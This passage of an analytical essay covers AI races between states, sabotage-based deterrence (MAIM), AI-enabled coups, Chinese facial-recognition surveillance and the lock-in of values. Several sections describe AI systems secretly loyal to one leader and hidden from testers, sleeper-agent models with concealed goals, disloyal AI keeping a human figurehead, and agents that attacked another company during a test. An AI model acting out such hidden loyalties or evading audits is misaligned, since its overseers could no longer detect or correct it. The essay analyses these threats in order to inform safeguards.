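The other two dangers remain even if the leader overcomes its rivals. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its makers' army if they lost control of it. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves less time to work out how to control it. If the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and voters as over foreign states.

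Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. They reject the usual view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

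If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to exceed 50 percent. The conclusion also depends on what a government expects to get if it races alone. If it expected 12, racing would always be the better choice, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusts its engineers, or simply likes the idea of dominance, may well value racing alone at more than 2.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Both outcomes would be equally bad for the United States, so it races. An agreement that cut the 20 percent to 5 percent would reverse the decision. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a formal model to argue that self-interest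 could lead countries to a moratorium.

This reliance on inspection is consistent with the result that information makes races more dangerous, because Armstrong and his co-authors modelled knowledge of how capable a rival is, in a world without agreements. An inspector who confirms that a rival has no superintelligence project lowers the pressure to race, but one who reports that the rival is two months behind may raise it.

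I would add a doubt about the inspections themselves.

 

Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from civilian AI and to need the largest data centres, which would make it easy to spot. But the AI that now seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic comes from the company's ordinary line of models, so inspectors might have to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one in the same building.

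### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project anyway, governments might use that threat to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would disable the rival's project, starting with covert interference in training runs, then moving on to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. The clearest red line would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without people.

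MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr thinks this reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, while MAIM would make readiness to strike first a permanent policy.

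Other critics doubt that the threat would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it hard to see how far a rival had got. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

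A hypothetical example shows how strong this last objection is. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, stopping is worth 0, and a sabotaged project wastes 10. If q is the probability of sabotage, racing is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive unless q is above about 91 percent. To deter the state, sabotage would have to be almost certain to work or destroy much more than the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can help without stopping every project. A determined racer would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. They think sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most labs have lax security and the chip supply chain is fragile. They also say that most projections put the step from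 automated research to superintelligence at months to years, rather than the days or weeks that some fear.

They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. On their account, intelligence agencies will spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts the policy. This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger of preventive attack, but a weaker defence of the policy, which has to produce better results than leaving those plans unannounced.

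*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but little enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. This balance may get harder to maintain over time. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rival states could stop them only with missiles, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

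Mazarr prefers formal promises between countries not to attack each other's AI projects, backed by good intelligence-gathering, continued investment and defences that let a country withstand an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one side take control of the other. Progress has so far sped up without a sudden jump, which fits his view. But MAIM is a plan in case a jump does come, which is when the promises he prefers would be hardest to keep.

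### What did America do with its nuclear monopoly?

The closest historical test of whether a winner would use its advantage is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It had fought for years to defeat its enemies, distrusted the Soviet Union, and expected the Soviets to build a bomb eventually. Yet it did not try to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union.

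The atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than it might seem to have done. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in declassified records that the country had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready for use, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender or prevent its army from advancing into Western Europe.

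The bomb reassured America's allies and let the United States send most of its soldiers home, but it didn't stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviet blockade of Berlin that summer. The United States responded to the blockade by flying supplies into Berlin and sending bombers to Britain as a warning, though the bombers could not carry atomic weapons.

Some people called for attacking or threatening rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, Navy secretary Francis Matthews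 suggested that the United States start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned his speech, and a week later President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

Several things kept the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. It had too few bombs, its people were tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. It also thought it had more time. In July 1948 the CIA put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, about four years after the actual date. Many American leaders also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong.

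The United States probably couldn't have won without unacceptable losses during its nuclear monopoly, so we can infer little from that period about what it would have done with a decisive advantage. The mid-1950s are a better test. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, against about 200 Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union had few ways to deliver them to America. President Eisenhower's government had considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954. So a state may decline to attack even when its advantage is very large, although in this case an attack would still have put America's European allies at great risk.

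The case applies only partly to AI. Bombs can't govern a conquered city, whereas AI could supply the soldiers, police and officials that an occupation needs. Owning bombs also didn't make it much easier to build better ones, while a lead in AI might keep growing because AI could help build better AI. A leader in AI that could disable a rival's forces without killing millions would face a weaker moral barrier than Truman did. It also might not have to answer to voters, as the American president did.

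The monopoly also shows why a leader's good intentions may not reassure its rivals. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first, rejected the plan and sped up its own project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways a state leading in AI could make such a promise more credible, such as building limits into its weapons or AI systems. A rule against striking first is hard to automate, because a machine would have to determine what counts as a first strike, and each side would push for criteria it could exploit. Confining a system to a certain territory is easier, because the system only has to detect its own location.

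*Demonstrating Restraint* also proposes that some of the leader's assets degrade automatically if it breaks its word. But the leader might train new AI systems without this mechanism, so someone would have to check what it is building, as they would under an agreement not to race.

### Racing and restraint since 2025

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 openly calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He also called for caution about the technology's "bad elements".

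Dominance in a technology is a vaguer aim than dominance over the world. Neither the American nor the Chinese government yet acts as if a decisive moment were near. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Export controls are the clearest sign of racing between states. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that the United States announced on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms can't use them in data centres there. US-based companies are exempt. China threatened countermeasures. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's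 Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, which implies that he cares more about keeping a lead than about denying China AI.

Companies have shown more restraint, mostly after their own systems misbehaved. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September after further incidents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model.

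Those decisions slowed OpenAI down and probably cost it money. They are some evidence against the simplest reading of the race model, in which a leader with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. But the model assumes that nothing goes wrong until somebody wins, while real labs have smaller failures along the way. Those failures can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, so a lab has selfish reasons to stop and fix them.

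The calls to slow down went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down alone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

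A change in Anthropic's rules shows why coordination matters. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a team that is only just ahead can't do much safety work without losing its lead. Meanwhile, Anthropic's progress has sped up.

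On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make the companies more careful, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

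After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

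An incident channel could still matter a great deal, because a government that can ask its rival about a strange event is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But neither government has publicly agreed to limit the AI it trains or to let the other inspect its data centres. The 2026 record therefore supports limited optimism. Without a binding agreement, companies will pause when they fear their own systems, and rival governments will cooperate when doing so doesn't weaken their position. But nobody has yet knowingly given up a lead to a rival, and no company or state has held an advantage large enough to show whether it would refrain from using it.

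## Can AI help a small group take power and keep it?

Every ruler so far has depended on other people to carry out orders. Soldiers fight, police make arrests, officials collect taxes, and workers produce what the state taxes. Most obey most of the time, but rulers who know they might refuse have to be careful what they order.

The need for helpers also makes plots hard to hide. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret (0.99^100). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

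Rulers have also had a reason to treat ordinary people well, because a country with healthy and capable citizens competes better with other countries. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this reason. He added that military coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy is historically the exception.

AI could weaken the check without replacing everyone. If a ruler still needed people for one job in 100, those people could refuse to work and hold up the rest. But a ruler who needs 500 people instead of 50,000 can pay or frighten them far more easily.

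### How could a small group use AI to seize power?

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that outperforms top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies are at risk.

The most direct way to seize power with AI is to build systems that openly obey one leader. A head of state could press the armed forces to buy drones and robots that put the leader's commands above the law. Commanders would probably be wary of such machines, but they might rush to adopt them for fear of a rival's robots. The leader wouldn't need to control the whole army this way, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

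Obedient AI in government offices could also run surveillance, spread propaganda and pick out opponents to target. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even use AI to replace the coup's supporters, who would then have little power to turn against the ruler.

AI could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that. Eventually, armies and ministries could be using models with the same loyalty. If AI had already replaced most of the company's researchers, few people would be able to notice. Governments would test the models before using them, but if the company were far ahead of the testers, it might hide the loyalty too well for them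 to find.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. This is evidence that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that anyone could pass such a goal down through several generations of models without detection.

The remaining route is for a few people to keep the strongest AI to themselves. Companies already finish some models months before they release them, and a project's leaders could cite security as a reason to restrict access further. They would then have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers their opponents lacked. They could search the constitution for legal weaknesses, hack robots that the army already owned, or design weapons without engineers who might alert the press.

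Davidson and his co-authors combine these routes in a short story set in 2030. The American government puts all its frontier AI development under one director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. The army deploys those systems, and when the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House.

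The scenario depends on an army that relies heavily on autonomous weapons and a single AI project far ahead of everyone who might check its work. Neither exists yet, but either could come about for reasons unrelated to a coup. Generals might want robots to keep up with a rival, and a government might merge its AI companies to win a race.

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* estimates the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at 10 percent. Spread evenly, that would be about 0.35 percent a year, but the risk would probably be concentrated in the years after AI became capable enough to help. The estimate is a judgement, because there is no record of similar cases to calculate it from.

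Power could also become concentrated without a coup. If AI made a few owners much richer and left the public unable to tell which claims were true, citizens could lose most of their influence even while they kept the vote. Safeguards against a sudden seizure of power would not prevent this.

### Which safeguards could work?

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that overlap with those against AI systems seizing power for themselves. Auditors would examine models for secret loyalties. Developers would tell outsiders what their models can do, monitor what the models do, and secure the training process against tampering by insiders. Government oversight and technically enforced terms of service would limit what even a company's own leaders could do with its AI.

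These safeguards must be in place before AI can meaningfully help plotters. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would help only if they can examine the models a company uses internally, since a plotter would use those first.

A powerful leader could remove the safeguards, which is an obvious weakness. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but reply that one person acting alone couldn't remove some of them, and that others would be harder to remove if they already worked well and many people understood why they existed. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards might stop a plot from starting.

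One argument is that leaders who didn't know who would end up on top would all want strong protections. If ten people had an equal chance of winning a struggle for power, each would have a 90 percent chance of losing. This is a good argument for acting early, because it loses force once one of the ten knows they have much better AI than the rest.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who took the danger of a coup seriously might put their own allies in charge of AI labs, so that any coup would come from their own side. Another commenter replied that this is a poor strategy because such alliances often break. The first agreed, but pointed out that both superpowers installed and supported dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War. Warnings about coups may therefore have the same drawback as warnings about a race, since fear that the other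 side will take control is a reason to take it first.

Even if a company gives control of its AI to a small, trustworthy group, a hacker could still impersonate a member or secretly change the training code. Concentrating control leaves fewer insiders who could start a coup, but makes their access more valuable to steal.

Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a power grab. Some labs make "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. When a commenter asked why anyone needs these models, the reply was that labs could plausibly do without them for internal work, make special versions for particular tests and delete those afterwards. A plotter would then have to retrain a model before using it, which would take time and might leave traces.

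But AI that defends certain values against everyone, including its developers, could itself cause lock-in if those values were wrong. One commenter therefore preferred AI that people can always adjust. However, whatever lets a legitimate government correct the AI may also let a usurper corrupt it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change would reduce this risk, but it would also slow down corrections that everyone needed.

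### Might a human coup prevent something worse?

The most unusual objection in the comments is that stopping human coups could do harm. Suppose humanity would lose 10 percent of the future's value under a human dictator and all of it in an AI takeover. If a coup ended the competition that made AI dangerous, it would be better than no coup whenever the chance of an AI takeover without one was above 10 percent.

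A good reply is that the risk of people seizing power with AI is linked to the risk of AI takeover. Anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it completely, because most people would oppose the plan and couldn't be asked to supervise the AI. If the AI hands power to the plotter, it was probably obedient already, so an AI takeover was never very likely. But an AI that isn't obedient would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself.

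Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI is obedient. If it is, the coup succeeds and the future keeps 90 percent of its value, compared with 100 percent without the coup. If it isn't, the coup lets the AI take over and the future keeps nothing. The coup doesn't improve the outcome in either case, even though the average risk of AI takeover is far above 10 percent. Another commenter doubted that a successful coup would prove much about obedience, since disloyal AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as it was convenient.

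The premise that a human dictator would be ten times less bad than an AI takeover is also disputable. Davidson has argued that one person's rule over the world might be even worse. Safeguards that reduce both risks look best under either view. Audits for hidden goals are one example, since they are useful whether a person or a training accident put the goals there.

### Why would one country's coup matter elsewhere?

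A coup in most countries chiefly harms the people who live there, but one in the country that leads in AI could also make it more likely that this lead eventually locks in values. Davidson suggests in *AI-enabled coups* that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize control of the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI.

The new ruler would control the country's chips, factories and armed forces, and could block any trade that spread its technology. Voters, courts and reluctant officials helped restrain American presidents who had a large nuclear advantage, but this ruler would have removed most of those limits. A person willing to overthrow a government at home is also more likely than the average leader to use force abroad. The coup therefore most affects the third link, the step from having dominance to using it.

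A coup would help less with the other steps toward lock-in. It would not stop Russia or China from retaliating with nuclear weapons, and if the AI race was close, rivals would have nearly equal AI. A coup could even weaken the United States abroad. The country would probably need its allies' help to outgrow the rest of the world, and democratic allies would have good reason to leave a bloc led by a dictator.

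Even without a coup, people in other countries could also lose out. An elected American government with AI powerful enough to control the world would answer only to American voters. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that the United Nations should control such AI. That would give more people a say but still put enormous power in one place.

### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition?

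Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the best evidence on AI and political control comes from existing regimes. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China between 2013 and 2020, before governments had today's general-purpose AI. They asked whether local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and whether it then made unrest less likely.

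"AI-tocracy" compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats with government purchasing records. The reports come from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from the news. The purchasing records include 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition firms. One 2018 contract, with a city police force in China's Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

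Unrest did lead to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. One standard deviation of unrest was about 18 events, far above the quarterly average of 2.4, because unrest varied so much from place to place. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

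Prefectures with more unrest might differ in other ways that also lead to purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On days when protests break out in several parts of China, a thunderstorm can change the odds of a protest in a particular prefecture for reasons unrelated to police plans. Unrest predicted from these weather differences had a larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

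They also used weather to test whether the technology worked. They compared how much weather favourable to unrest increased it in prefectures that had already bought different amounts of the technology. Simply comparing levels of unrest would mislead, because the places with the most unrest bought the most. The figures below follow from their estimates.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
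|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | 25 percent weaker |
| Police facial recognition and cameras combined | 62 percent weaker |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 5 percent weaker, which could be chance |

Cameras alone made no clear difference. The contrast between police and other public bodies makes it less likely that calm prefectures were simply rich, well run or inclined to adopt new technology. The result also held when the economists accounted for past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' hopes of promotion.

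The estimates are imprecise, though. For police facial recognition alone, the 95 percent interval runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. The technology also seems to have reduced surges of unrest more than the usual level of unrest. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference, and prefectures with more facial recognition and cameras combined had more unrest. That could be because police bought the equipment where they expected trouble. The combined equipment was associated with less unrest only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than average.

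The change in police work is more directly relevant to a ruler's need for cooperation. About a year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software had begun to replace some of the people who enforce the state's orders. But the ruler still depended on officers to read the results and make the arrests.

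### Do repression and AI strengthen each other?

The purchases also helped the firms. Within two years of its first police contract after local unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, a rise of 49 percent, some of them for commercial customers. The firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression can fund innovation, which then makes repression more effective. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

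If the cycle works through exports, a regime could buy tools of control that it couldn't develop itself. The economists found 176 export deals among 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, drawing partly on a bibliography on AI surveillance that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compiled in 2019. The bibliography covers 75 countries and includes sellers outside China. Its entries include Huawei's work on a "safe city" in Laos, a German company's security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China, and Israeli software that Brazilian police used against drug smugglers.

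These examples are a reason not to treat exports as a measure of repression. The same system may find a kidnapped child in one city and a protest organiser in another, depending on who controls it and whether a court can stop them. Governments that already repress their people are also more likely to buy surveillance, so if repressive countries have more cameras, the repression may have come first, as the unrest did in China.

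Worldwide trends in autocracy have the same problem. Democracy had begun to weaken in many countries by the mid-2000s, before facial recognition was widely available, so AI can't have started that decline. It may have helped some rulers consolidate power later, but a global count of autocracies can't separate AI's effects from those of economic crises, wars and polarised politics. The Chinese study is stronger evidence because it compares places under the same national government and uses weather that local police couldn't control.

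### How can AI help a ruler's opponents?

Opponents have often benefited from new technology too. Beraja and colleagues cite research from many countries which found that the spread of social media and other communication technology helped protest movements and populist parties. That research did not cover AI, but AI can translate messages, help a small group organise and produce material faster than a censor can read it.

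Their own study is an example of AI that helps outsiders examine an autocracy. It used software to find reports of unrest in the news, and a neural network trained on 13,000 human-labelled examples to sort the firms' products by purpose and intended customer. The network identified the purpose correctly 98 percent of the time, but the customer only 72 percent of the time. Journalists could search contracts for corruption in a similar way, and a court could use AI to review evidence that would otherwise take its staff years.

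This help has limits. The researchers could study the contracts because the Chinese government published them, and it could stop publishing them. A court that uses AI to reach a sound judgment still needs someone to enforce it. If the police are machines that obey the president, the court may know which law the president broke but be unable to enforce its ruling.

Rulers also have trouble finding out what people think, because frightened citizens hide their views and officials hide bad news. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that reports of local protests help China's central government learn what local officials would rather conceal. A ruler who prevented every protest would lose that source of information.

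AI surveillance could provide other information, but it would be less reliable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning a protest. A system that flags 99 percent of them, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, will list 990 protesters and about 100,000 other people. Police can't investigate them all, and harassing them would create new opponents. A ruler who had enough AI investigators and didn't mind occasional mistakes could reduce this problem by having them check every name.

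AI probably helps whoever already controls the police, the data and the courts more than it helps their opponents. In a democracy where different people control these, AI could help either side more. The period before a seizure of power is therefore especially important, because opponents can use AI far more freely then than afterward.

### Does control over years tell us about permanent control?

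The Chinese data cover seven years, and the effects appear from one quarter to the next. That is far from permanent control. Suppose a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that risk by 25 percent, the regime would last about 67 years on average, and if AI cut it by half, 100 years. For the regime to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, AI would have to cut the risk by more than 96 percent.

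These cases would be hard to tell apart after seven years of observation. A regime with a 2 percent annual risk of collapse has an 87 percent chance of surviving that long, and one with a 1 percent risk has a 93 percent chance. The calculation also assumes that reducing unrest reduces the risk of collapse equally. That assumption is generous, because regimes also fall through splits among their leaders, disputed successions and defeat in war.

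Beraja and colleagues compare China's AI industry with aerospace in the Soviet Union and chemical engineering in imperial Germany, two earlier cases in which innovation and an undemocratic state seem to have supported each other. Neither state lasted a century. Imperial Germany collapsed in 1918 as it lost the First World War, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after many of its own officials had stopped defending it. Facial recognition that deterred street protests would not have prevented either collapse. Replacing officials and soldiers with AI might have prevented the Soviet one, because the state would have depended on the loyalty of far fewer people, but no government has yet tried to rule that way.

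## Could a ruling group's values be fixed indefinitely?

Many rulers have wanted their order to last forever, and none has succeeded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group the causes of such failures into death and succession, rebellion, foreign intervention, and technological or social change. They argue that AGI could make all of these far less dangerous to a regime, so the fall of past regimes is weak evidence that future ones must fall too.

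### What has ended regimes and creeds

Long-serving autocrats most often leave office by dying. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, used data from 1992 to 2019 to examine leaders outside monarchies who had ruled for at least 20 years. Of these leaders, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent lost power in revolts and 10 percent lost it in coups.

The regime usually survives the leader, though. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports an earlier study by the same two political scientists, which covered all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. According to the political science site Good Authority, coups occurred in 6 percent of cases in the year a ruler died, compared with 32 percent when rulers left in other ways. Part of the reason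 is that a dictator who stays in power until death usually has loyal followers, and they want a successor who will protect their privileges.

But a regime can survive while its aims change. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power to rivals long before they grow old.

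Mortality can also weaken a ruler while he is still alive, because he has to plan for a successor. Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped turn the elite against him before the 2011 revolution. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave Kazakhstan's presidency to a chosen successor but kept control of the security council, until the successor forced him out in January 2022. A ruler who never aged, or who left power to an AI with the same values, would not need a human heir.

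Rebellions succeed when soldiers and officials join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Finnveden and colleagues think loyal AI in all the critical jobs would prevent the first kind. The second kind would be prevented if the regime had a large enough power advantage over its population.

AGI would not by itself stop foreigners from intervening. Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreign examples can also undermine a regime's creed without an invasion. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. To remove these foreign threats, a regime would need to dominate the world or form part of a world government, unless territory became so easy to defend that outsiders no longer mattered.

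New technology can help new values spread, as the printing press helped Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect this effect to end at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. The effect might weaken before then. If one coalition already had overwhelming power and as many loyal AI workers as it wanted, a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless faction enough to overthrow it.

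These causes may not explain everything. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so that a few lasted for millennia. Conquests and droughts ended many of these states, but something had apparently made the older ones less able to recover. A regime that removed the visible causes of collapse might still be weakened in the same way.

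Values sometimes survive changes of regime, too. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research linking civic life in Italian cities today to whether those cities were free in the Middle Ages. But this is a difference in average attitudes between cities, and a ruler who wanted to preserve an exact programme would need something more reliable.

### How would an institution preserve its aims?

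Finnveden and colleagues claim that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but only if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. That is a large condition, and they argue mainly that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

The institution would store its values in AI minds, because a written text leaves too much out. We can't ask the writers of the Bible, for example, what they think of a new technology. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later generations could start it up and question it. If people learn to emulate human brains on computers, the institution could store emulations of the founders.

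Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1) and using the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with 25, less than once in 10 billion billion. In a comment on the report, Finnveden says that storing everything this way would be a heavy burden, but that storing only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would be a small one. Keeping copies in many places would protect the files against fires and earthquakes.

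In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a ruling group might fix its values indefinitely. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then design every military and police AI to obey that constitution. It would also store the AGI's original parameters and reload them to check that the working systems still have the same goals as they learn and change. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify the other's AI.

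The institution would also have to survive disasters and enemies. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, even a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37 percent chance of surviving natural risks for a million years (0.9999^10,000). An AI civilisation should do better, because large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the skies cleared.

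To guard against human enemies, the institution could assign an AI to watch every person. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion, and AGI would probably make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from settling space beyond its control.

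They think the arguments about storage and protection are solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing the stored values. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by not changing at all. Over billions of years, the institution might meet aliens it couldn't defeat. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

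### Immortal rulers and designed successors

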